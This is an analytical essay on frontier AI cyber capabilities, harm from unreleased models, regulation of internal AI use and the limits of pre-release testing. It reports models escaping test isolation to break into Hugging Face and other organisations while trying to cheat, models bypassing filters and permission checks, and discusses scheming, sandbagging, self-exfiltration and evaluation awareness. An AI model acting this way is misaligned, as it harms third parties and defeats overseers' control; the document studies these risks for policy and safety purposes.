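The strongest argument for releasing a model with safeguards is that far more people can use it, for defence and for work unrelated to security. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten its filters, and give fuller access to defenders it has checked. This approach works only if the safeguards hold against persistent attackers and the checks on users are effective. The NCSC reports that some attackers get access to AI models through illegal resellers, which makes it harder for a developer to know who its users are.

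By September, the two companies had come to take a similar approach, letting the public use most of a model while withholding its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic had released its next model in two versions, the filtered Fable 5 for everyone and the less restricted Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, beginning with those in Glasswing. OpenAI made Astra generally available but restricted its most advanced cyber functions.

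Anthropic's original decision to withhold Mythos Preview was sound because defenders had an urgent backlog of flaws to fix and attackers had no comparable public model. Permanently withholding every strong model would be harder to justify, since each head start for defenders is temporary and most of them get no access. General release of a Critical model can be reasonable if its safeguards work. AISI's December result doesn't show whether they do, because AISI tested the models with their safeguards off.

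### Did cyberattacks become more severe?

The tests strongly support the claim that better models let more people attempt serious attacks, with a better chance of success. This is one part of the argument that misuse gets worse as capability rises. At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 runs. Money and specialist skill would be much smaller obstacles than before, but an attacker would still need a version of the model without working safeguards, and most real targets would have defences that AISI's network lacked.

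The argument that each attack does more harm works differently here than in biology, because a cyberattack can become more severe without a new kind of weapon if the attacker can reach a more important target. Power grids and banks are often better protected than small firms, and breaking into them can harm far more people. A model that can defeat strong defences therefore increases the possible damage as well as the number of attacks. A single unknown flaw in popular software can also expose millions of machines.

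The move from The Last Ones to Zero Energy is evidence that models are advancing to better-protected targets, but it isn't direct evidence that they can do more damage. In Zero Energy, the models had to gain administrative control of one part of the network. AISI didn't measure what an attacker could have done next, or how much the models would help a human attacker.

The main change in real attacks so far is that they have become more frequent. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen AI-driven attacks rise markedly since September. Attackers were working faster, more persistently and more cheaply, often with inexpensive open models. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC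 similarly expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks more than it changes attackers' goals.

One would expect this pattern if the most capable models were still hard for attackers to use. It may also mean that attackers do not need them while old weaknesses remain easy to exploit. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The December result makes this forecast more plausible.

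### Have defenders offset the risk?

Defenders have made large gains, but probably not enough to offset the growth in attackers' abilities. According to Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in October alone, and big technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

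These figures count repairs, not the flaws that remain. In an invented example, a network has 20 serious flaws, and an attacker's model has a 10% chance of finding each one. The attacker then has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If defenders fix half the flaws, that chance falls only to 65%, and they have to fix 18 to bring it down to 19%. If a better model then has a 30% chance of finding each flaw, the attacker's chance of finding at least one of the remaining two rises to 51%. A record month of repairs may therefore reduce the danger only slightly.

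Security fixes also protect only those who install them. A software maker can publish an update in a day, but a hospital may have to test it first or may depend on equipment that no longer gets updates. Horne blamed "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", and better AI models alone can't ensure that organisations pay to fix them.

Attackers can also give AI more freedom. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, but a defender's agent that crashes the computers it is protecting causes the kind of damage it was supposed to prevent.

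In September, and again in early November, officials and experts had seen no increase in real attacks comparable to the surge in repairs. By late November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. These findings are compatible if attackers are mainly using AI to exploit old flaws faster, while new ones are being fixed before many attackers can use them. In that case, the head start from projects such as Glasswing has helped, but it has done little for organisations that had left older flaws unfixed.

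## Can a model do harm before it is released, and which rules apply then?

A model can do harm before its release. In 2026, unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during cyber tests. Few rules apply at that stage. California requires large developers to report confidentially on the risks of using their models internally, while New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. Neither state requires a developer to get permission before its staff use a new model. Federal measures have mostly concerned access by outsiders.

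### The trouble with waiting for release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* challenged the usual practice of concentrating safety tests just before a model's public release. A powerful AI model can endanger people who have never used it while it is still inside the company. Testing just before release makes more sense for cars, because the main danger is to the people who will ride in them, and a car that never leaves the factory endangers almost nobody outside.

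The analogy also fails because a developer can't easily undo the danger. If the developer stops using a model, its staff can no longer misuse it, but someone could still steal the weights. METR therefore considers training harder to reverse than either internal use or public release.

METR prefers to compare AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strong security long before anyone has a product to sell. This comparison also has limits, because scientists usually know that a pathogen is dangerous before they work on it, while a developer may learn what its model can do only by testing it. METR applies the comparison only to models that might automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. It also accepts that tests before release are necessary, since they can prevent much misuse by customers.

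### Theft, insiders and the model itself

METR describes three ways an unreleased model can cause harm. The simplest is theft, where someone copies the weights, or learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model, and then runs it without the developer's filters. Testing those filters does not reduce this risk.

Employees could also misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. They may be able to use versions that refuse less than the public one, and few people outside the company would know. Tests that start only after staff have begun using the model come too late to prevent such misuse. METR also doubts that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful systems.

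Finally, a model could take harmful actions that nobody asked for. An AI agent working inside the company might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or pressure people into helping it. METR warned that this could happen even during training.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines two scenarios in more detail. In the first, a company uses a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, to automate AI research or even to replace safety researchers. The model gains access to more systems and computing power through its ordinary work, and can influence how the company builds its successors. In the second, one company's AI research speeds up so much that the company gains enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside notices.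 This scenario is broader than METR's concern about insiders because no employee has to break the company's rules.

A model may be more dangerous inside the company than in public. Stix and colleagues point out that the internal version may have fewer safeguards and more permissions, and that the company may use it for its most valuable work, including AI research. When they wrote, they found no public evidence of whether companies scrutinized internal models less.

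Secrecy makes each of these dangers harder to prepare for. METR gives the example of an image generator that can produce realistic pictures of any scene. People who don't know it exists have less reason to doubt photographs, so anyone with access can fool them more easily.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

During an internal cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and were looking for ways to cheat on the test. They took limited private data from Hugging Face and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, but did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

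According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model the company had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also took part. A rule requiring tests only before release would not have covered the research model. The harm also happened during a test, which further weakens the car analogy, because a car in a crash test can't leave the laboratory and damage someone else's property.

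OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It concluded that its models had learned to cheat and to persist with impossible tasks, and that it had not applied its usual safeguards to these evaluations. The company already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most internal coding agents. Its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face if it had covered this evaluation.

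An OpenAI team had already seen models getting unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how serious it was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring in all training and evaluation that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strictly.

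### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Two of the four involved versions that Anthropic never released: an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Another involved Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use.

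All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. On 9 September, after further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had also been misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to complete their task. The company regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

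The internal research model stopped once it recognised that it was attacking a real system. But when Anthropic reran parts of the incident, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped only by chance. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. It built a monitor that can block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person. Outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards must now agree to isolate their tests, state clearly what is off limits and monitor each run as it happens.

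*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic had already introduced before letting a model work more widely as an agent inside the company. Such a review can detect only the problems it is designed to test for, and Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

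### How far the incidents support METR

The incidents are strong evidence that models can take harmful actions before release. OpenAI's case also supports METR's warning about training, because its models first got around their restrictions during training runs. But the incidents provide no evidence about theft or misuse by employees. They are weaker evidence about everyday internal use, because they happened in tests that encouraged hacking and left out many safeguards. OpenAI found that adding the software and instructions used in the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test.

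METR recommended that developers forecast what their models will be able to do and, at a minimum, test them for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. Forecasting might have helped in the Hugging Face case. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that benchmarks and expert assessments had already led people to expect models capable of such an attack. Those sources were much less useful for predicting whether a model would attack a real company to cheat on a test.

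Earlier testing alone would not have prevented the break-ins, because they happened during testing. METR's other recommendation, better monitoring and security inside the company, fits the evidence better, because a developer needs a secure environment before it can safely test how dangerous a model is.

### Which rules reach unreleased models?

Five measures are relevant, but most of them cover only part of the time between training and release.

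| Measure | What triggers it | Who sees the result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A state office, in confidence | No approval needed; most reportable incidents involve death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developing a frontier model; a critical safety incident | The public sees the safety framework; a state regulator receives incident reports | Not in force until 1 January 2027 |
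| EU Code of Practice | Signing the code, which supports duties for models on the EU market | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office | Weak coverage of purely internal models |
| US executive order of June 2026 | A developer volunteers a model with advanced cyber abilities | Federal agencies, in confidence | Voluntary, and timed to outside access |
| Export-control letter of June 2026 | A government decision about two named models | Anthropic, until the letter leaked | No general rule or published threshold |

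### California and New York

SB 53 comes closest to regulating internal use. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they secure the weights of unreleased models and govern their own use of them, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. They must also submit confidential summaries of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

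Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments removed the requirement to publish assessments of internal models, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Even if a company's summary worries the state office, the law gives the office no power to stop the company from using the model.

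The definition of a critical safety incident excludes many incidents that injure nobody. Goodwin (2025), another law firm, lists the main categories. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it results in death or injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether it had to be reported would probably have depended on whether the models' conduct met the test for deception.

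When an incident qualifies, the developer normally has 15 days to report it and must state whether it involved internal use. Anthropic revised its explanation almost six weeks after its first disclosure. A report filed within 15 days would have contained the earlier, mistaken explanation, so regulators need corrections as well as prompt reports.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they protect unreleased weights and govern internal use, whereas California requires them to describe their approach. Under New York's law, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

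Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, which could make the act stronger in practice than California's law. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the amendments removed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's definition of an incident is also mostly limited to cases of death or injury.

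New York and California both set the cut-off for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations. Based on the figure that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, so even some of the most capable models may fall outside both laws. A federal challenge could weaken these laws further. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy of minimal regulation.

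### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the additional duties for models that pose systemic risk. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to protect the model's weights before release. They send the AI Office a report on the model by the time they put it on the EU market.

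This covers more of a model's development than a single test before release would. But the Act's duties mainly concern models put on the EU market and, according to its recitals, should generally not apply to a model used only for internal processes. A developer therefore has to consider risk early if it plans to release a model, but may have no duty to report on a model it only ever uses internally. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026.

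Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU. They found that "deploy" could usually include more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. Regulators could therefore apply some existing laws to internal models, though courts might disagree.

### Washington's 30 days

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The head of the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners".

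PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) described the vetting as happening before public release, but the order sets the vetting period by the date trusted partners get access, which is earlier. Federal experts could therefore see a model well before the public does, but possibly months after the developer's own staff. If the company never planned to share the model, there would be no release date to start the process. The order covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model that was dangerous only in biology.

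The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. An essay in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from an existing or new statute. A later piece in Just Security called the classified test a sound basis for mandatory review and criticised the administration for not making the review binding. One official had suggested vetting models before release, as is done with new drugs. METR's objection would also apply to that plan, because drug approval is designed to check products that are about to reach consumers.

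Outsiders cannot tell how the voluntary system works. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration had met its August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which could affect the tests that Britain's AISI runs.

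The process may also be less voluntary than its name implies. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, reported that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration, and that the government vetted the users. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The order allows companies to refuse, but they have to consider what else the government might do.

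### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a much harsher measure. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July.

Fable 5 was already the publicly accessible version, as the Brennan Center (2026) noted, so the letter was not a rule for unreleased models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because the government had acted after release, without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. It reported that Amazon's finding of a way around the model's safeguards had apparently prompted the decision.

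The legal basis is also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. But someone who sends a question to Fable never sees its weights or code. The department might reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Yet the export rules do not treat sharing compiled software with a foreign national inside the country as an export, even though experts can sometimes work out the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the department's action.

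Direct access to weights, however, probably does count as releasing technology, according to the Harvard Law Review. Export law might therefore apply more clearly to a company whose foreign employees handle the weights of an unreleased model than to the public's use of a chatbot. It would still be a poor safety rule, because it would restrict people by nationality and do nothing about harmful actions by the model.

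### Should governments regulate internal use?

Disclosure can create danger. A thief won't try to steal a model without knowing it exists, and competitors could learn which research methods work. METR accepts that secrecy offers some protection, but replies that a company can publish its rules for internal use without immediately announcing everything its models can do, much as security researchers delay publishing the details of a new software flaw. Stix and colleagues recommend sharing sensitive information only with selected staff and government agencies. Confidential reports would address most of these concerns, though the public would have to trust those agencies to act on them.

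OpenAI reported that its new controls required substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in a programme that began before its incidents came to light, and paused most new product features. Smaller developers might struggle to do the same, but California and New York apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic both decided that they needed much of this work, even though no law required it.

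Rules could also slow research and help foreign competitors. Trump postponed signing an earlier version of his order because he feared it would weaken the country's technological lead. Requiring permission for every experiment would be especially damaging, since developers run so many. Requiring every internal model to have the full public safeguards would also be a mistake, because testers need versions without them. A better rule would require secure isolation and live monitoring for tests of the most capable models, and let approved research continue.

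A rule that applied to every American developer would at least keep careful companies from losing ground to careless domestic rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing development. They argued that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. A national law can't remove competition from developers abroad, so strict limits on research are harder to justify without an international agreement.

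Reporting duties are much easier to defend. If an unreleased model breaks into another organisation's systems, its developer should have to tell a regulator even if nobody is hurt. This would require only a modest change to the state laws and would not force the developer to reveal how it built the model.

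## Why is it hard to assess a model's risk before release?

A law requiring companies to test a new model before using it would only be as good as the tests. Results go out of date as the model improves, and testers may not get the model to show everything it can do. The strongest models now pass many of the tests that used to reveal their limits, and they can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Outside evaluators could catch a developer's mistakes, but they see only part of the evidence, often late. Developers have partial remedies for all of these problems, but most take time, and developers have less time when progress is faster.

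### How much can a model gain between tests?

The capability gained between two tests is the rate of progress multiplied by the time between them. Developers can allow for this gain with a safety margin, by setting the alarm level below the level they consider dangerous. If a model scores just below the alarm level on one test, the margin has to cover everything gained before the next.

Anthropic's models gained about 13.6 points a year on the company's capability index before Mythos Preview, while dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. If models are tested every six months, they gain 6.8 points between tests at the first rate and 14.5 at the second. A 7-point margin is just enough to last between tests at the earlier rate, but it runs out in about three months at the recent one.

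The company also needs time to respond. If it takes two months to build filters and tighten security after an alarm, and development continues meanwhile, the margin has to cover eight months of progress.

| Points gained a year | Gain in three months | Gain in six months | Gain in six months plus two to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| 29 | 7.3 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

These figures are based on the assumption that progress is smooth, but a single new model can exceed a 7-point margin. Mythos Preview scored roughly eight points above Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months older. Developers also test each important new model, which should catch such a jump before release, but not necessarily before their own staff start using the model.

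A company can schedule tests by progress instead of by date. Anthropic's 2023 policy used both, requiring new tests every three months and whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) rose fourfold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the company's later example, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months. If progress is twice as fast, it takes less than four months, so tests become more frequent. But effective compute is a poor measure of a model's gains from new tools or reinforcement learning.

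A wider safety margin is the simplest remedy, but it also flags models that are still safe, so the company either restricts useful models or gets used to overriding its own warnings. Nobody knows how to convert index points into skill at making a weapon, so a developer can't tell whether a 14.5-point difference means a small or a large increase in biology skills.

Forecasts could let a company start on safeguards before any warning signs appear, but even specialists' forecasts can soon prove wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in mid-January about METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert would need) at which a model succeeds half the time. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance of more than about 40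 hours. By early March, she considered this much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours.

The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean there had been hardly any progress since January, while the high end would mean a model had already passed the optimistic end of her forecast for December. A company that relied on such forecasts would have trouble telling how wrong they had been, even afterwards.

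Testing during training shortens the interval without requiring a forecast. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company usually tests several saved versions of a model during training. It bases its final decision on the version it plans to release and on the trend in the earlier ones. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early version that hasn't had its later training. It may have the knowledge for a task but fail because it follows instructions badly. Early tests are therefore most likely to miss abilities that depend on the last stages of training.

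### What can testers fail to bring out?

If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the right prompt, tools or budget.

Assessing a model's risk before release is hard partly because the model may refuse test tasks. Anthropic found that refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's results in expert exercises, uplift trials and automated tests on known biological weapons, so for several of these scores it used an earlier version without the training that makes a model refuse. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. Testers had to choose between a final model whose refusals masked some of its ability and an earlier one that might not yet have had all of that ability.

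Filters also hide a model's ability. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a computer's command line. Its cyber filters had interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. When Fable 5 returned after its withdrawal in the summer, many users thought Anthropic had made it worse. An outside tester found that the weights were unchanged and that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone who tests only the public version may be measuring a mixture of two models.

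The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Anthropic updated its version of a virology test to support the settings that control how long newer models think. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version. On the new one, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right, so a developer couldn't use this test to show that one model was safer than the other.

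Expert testers can also disagree about how much a model helps them. Anthropic asked experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 helped them. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. If Anthropic had hired only the third chemist, it would have recorded no uplift in chemistry.

Larger gains can come after testing, when people find better ways to use or train a model. In Booz Allen's hacking tests, better scaffolding closed the gap between weaker models and Claude Mythos. Heim and Koessler cited estimates in 2024 that work after pretraining can improve a model as much as using five to twenty times the training compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that equals nine to sixteen months of progress. A developer will already have made many of these improvements before its final tests, so the remaining gain should usually be smaller. But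 if a model's weights are public, anyone can keep improving it for years.

The best remedy is to test like a determined attacker, with an unfiltered model, good tools, a large computing budget and several skilled testers. Developers can then add a margin for techniques nobody has found yet. But testers can never be sure they have finished. AISI's results for Mythos Preview were still improving when the tests reached their token limit, and a higher limit would have made every test more expensive.

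Tests can also overstate what a model can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations implied that models could handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data supported and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks often have vague goals and depend on information that isn't written down.

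This is a strong reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of how long a model can replace an employee. It is less reassuring about misuse, because some attackers can keep trying until they succeed, while an employer needs work to be right nearly every time. If a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time, five independent attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. Naam's figures compare real work with extrapolated scores, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

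### What happens when models pass the tests?

A developer can use an easy test to rule out a dangerous ability. If a model can't answer textbook questions about viruses, it can't guide someone through making a virus. Once a model answers all the questions, the test is saturated, meaning the developer knows only that the model's ability is above the test's level.

Saturation has long been routine in AI research. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions that models had largely mastered. In early 2025, researchers replaced it with the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model at first scored 13.4%. A later model, Gemini 3.1, scored 44.7%. Safety tests also saturate, but a developer may have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has built a harder replacement.

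Mythos 5.1 passed most of Anthropic's automated tests for known biological weapons. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On the updated virology test, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model had crossed the capability threshold, so it applied the protections for that threshold as a precaution.

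That precaution works when a developer already has suitable safeguards, but it helps less with a threshold that would require new ones. In a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds on harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people.

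A test can also be a poor guide to risk even if models haven't saturated it. Anthropic plans to retire a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, although Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets. The automatic grading may reject some designs that would work and accept others that wouldn't.

Frontier models also rarely pass the quickest safety check, a comparison with an older model already known to be safe. The world's best model will seldom score lower than its predecessors, so its developer has to use slower tests that rely on experts.

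METR has tried to keep ahead by adding harder tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the error bars for recent models. But in its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. If a model solves almost all of the longest tasks, testers have few failures from which to estimate its limit.

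Testing models on harder tasks takes many hours of expert work because researchers need to know how long each task would take a person. Having one expert attempt each of 31 eight-hour tasks takes about 250 hours, and this rises to about 5,000 hours if each task takes a working month. Cotra notes that researchers have guessed the human time for long tasks more often than they have measured it, which makes the newest estimates less certain.

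By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models were also "getting harder to measure". Their update for METR added longer tasks and tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

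Tasks like these are far from saturated, so they can still reveal a model's limits. They also come closer to the judgement that Anthropic's thresholds for new weapons and AI research describe. But people have to grade them, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement. On test design, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

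Developers are therefore likely to depend more on expert judgement and less on scores. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's decisions about its thresholds as ultimately "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well. Experts can catch problems that a score misses, such as a fatal mistake in a plan that looks complete. But commercial pressure can influence judgement more easily than a score, particularly if the developer hasn't stated a cut-off in advance.

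### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Testers want to know how a model will behave in real use, when its actions have consequences. If the model can distinguish a test from real use, it might behave better in the test, or deliberately perform badly to hide a dangerous skill, which researchers call sandbagging.

To check whether its models treat a situation as a test, Anthropic examines their internal activity during automated audits, which put a model in situations that might lead it to misbehave. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

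cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. The post also finds the company's wording too confusing to establish how common awareness is. The first objection is the more important one, because a model could recognise every test and still be safe if it behaved the same way everywhere.

A model's ability to recognise tests could make an audit understate its bad behaviour slightly or greatly. Suppose an audit finds bad behaviour in 1% of transcripts. If the model behaved perfectly in the 43% where it recognised a test, and those transcripts were otherwise typical, it would misbehave in about 1.8% of the rest. But a model might be best at recognising the situations designed to tempt it. If it recognised 95% of those and behaved well only for that reason, its true rate of bad behaviour would be 20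 times the measured rate. The average rate of awareness isn't enough to tell which case applies.

Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's four break-ins, models told they were in a simulation kept attacking real systems despite evidence that the systems were real. A model that treats tests as harmless games could look more dangerous in an audit than it is in ordinary work, but it could also be very dangerous whenever it mistakes the real world for a test.

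One way to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is to run the same scenario in more and less realistic versions and compare the results. Researchers can also try to suppress the model's internal signs of this awareness and run the scenario again. Both methods would help measure the effect that cheema asks about. However, a capable model may recognise even the realistic version as a test, and changing a model's internal activity can alter other behaviour.

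Monitoring real use avoids some of this difficulty because most real work contains no test for the model to recognise. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-running deception. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, however, the model got around filters or broken permission checks, or started other agents with those checks disabled, in order to finish the user's task.

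That is useful evidence against the worst fears, but it doesn't rule them out. A rate of 0.01% would still mean a thousand cases in ten million responses. Anthropic also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing hidden side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A clean record is less reassuring when a model is good at avoiding detection. And if the evidence comes from monitoring how staff use the model, it arrives only after the model is already at work, possibly with access to valuable systems.

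### How much can outside evaluators see?

Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. It also gave outside evaluators versions with and without the training that makes a model refuse requests, and considered their findings when deciding to launch. These evaluators have less reason than the company to want a particular result, but they usually have much less time and information.

Some evaluators don't have the staff to keep up even with public models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may publish measurements some time after a model's release and may skip some models.

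The frontier can advance considerably during a long investigation. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took eleven weeks. At 29 index points a year, the frontier moves about 6 points in that time, almost all of a 7-point margin. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline METR's requests and redact what it had shared, though METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material.

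Outside review is useful even under these limits. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in the supporting staff survey. It also found that the report's argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it. But METR notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

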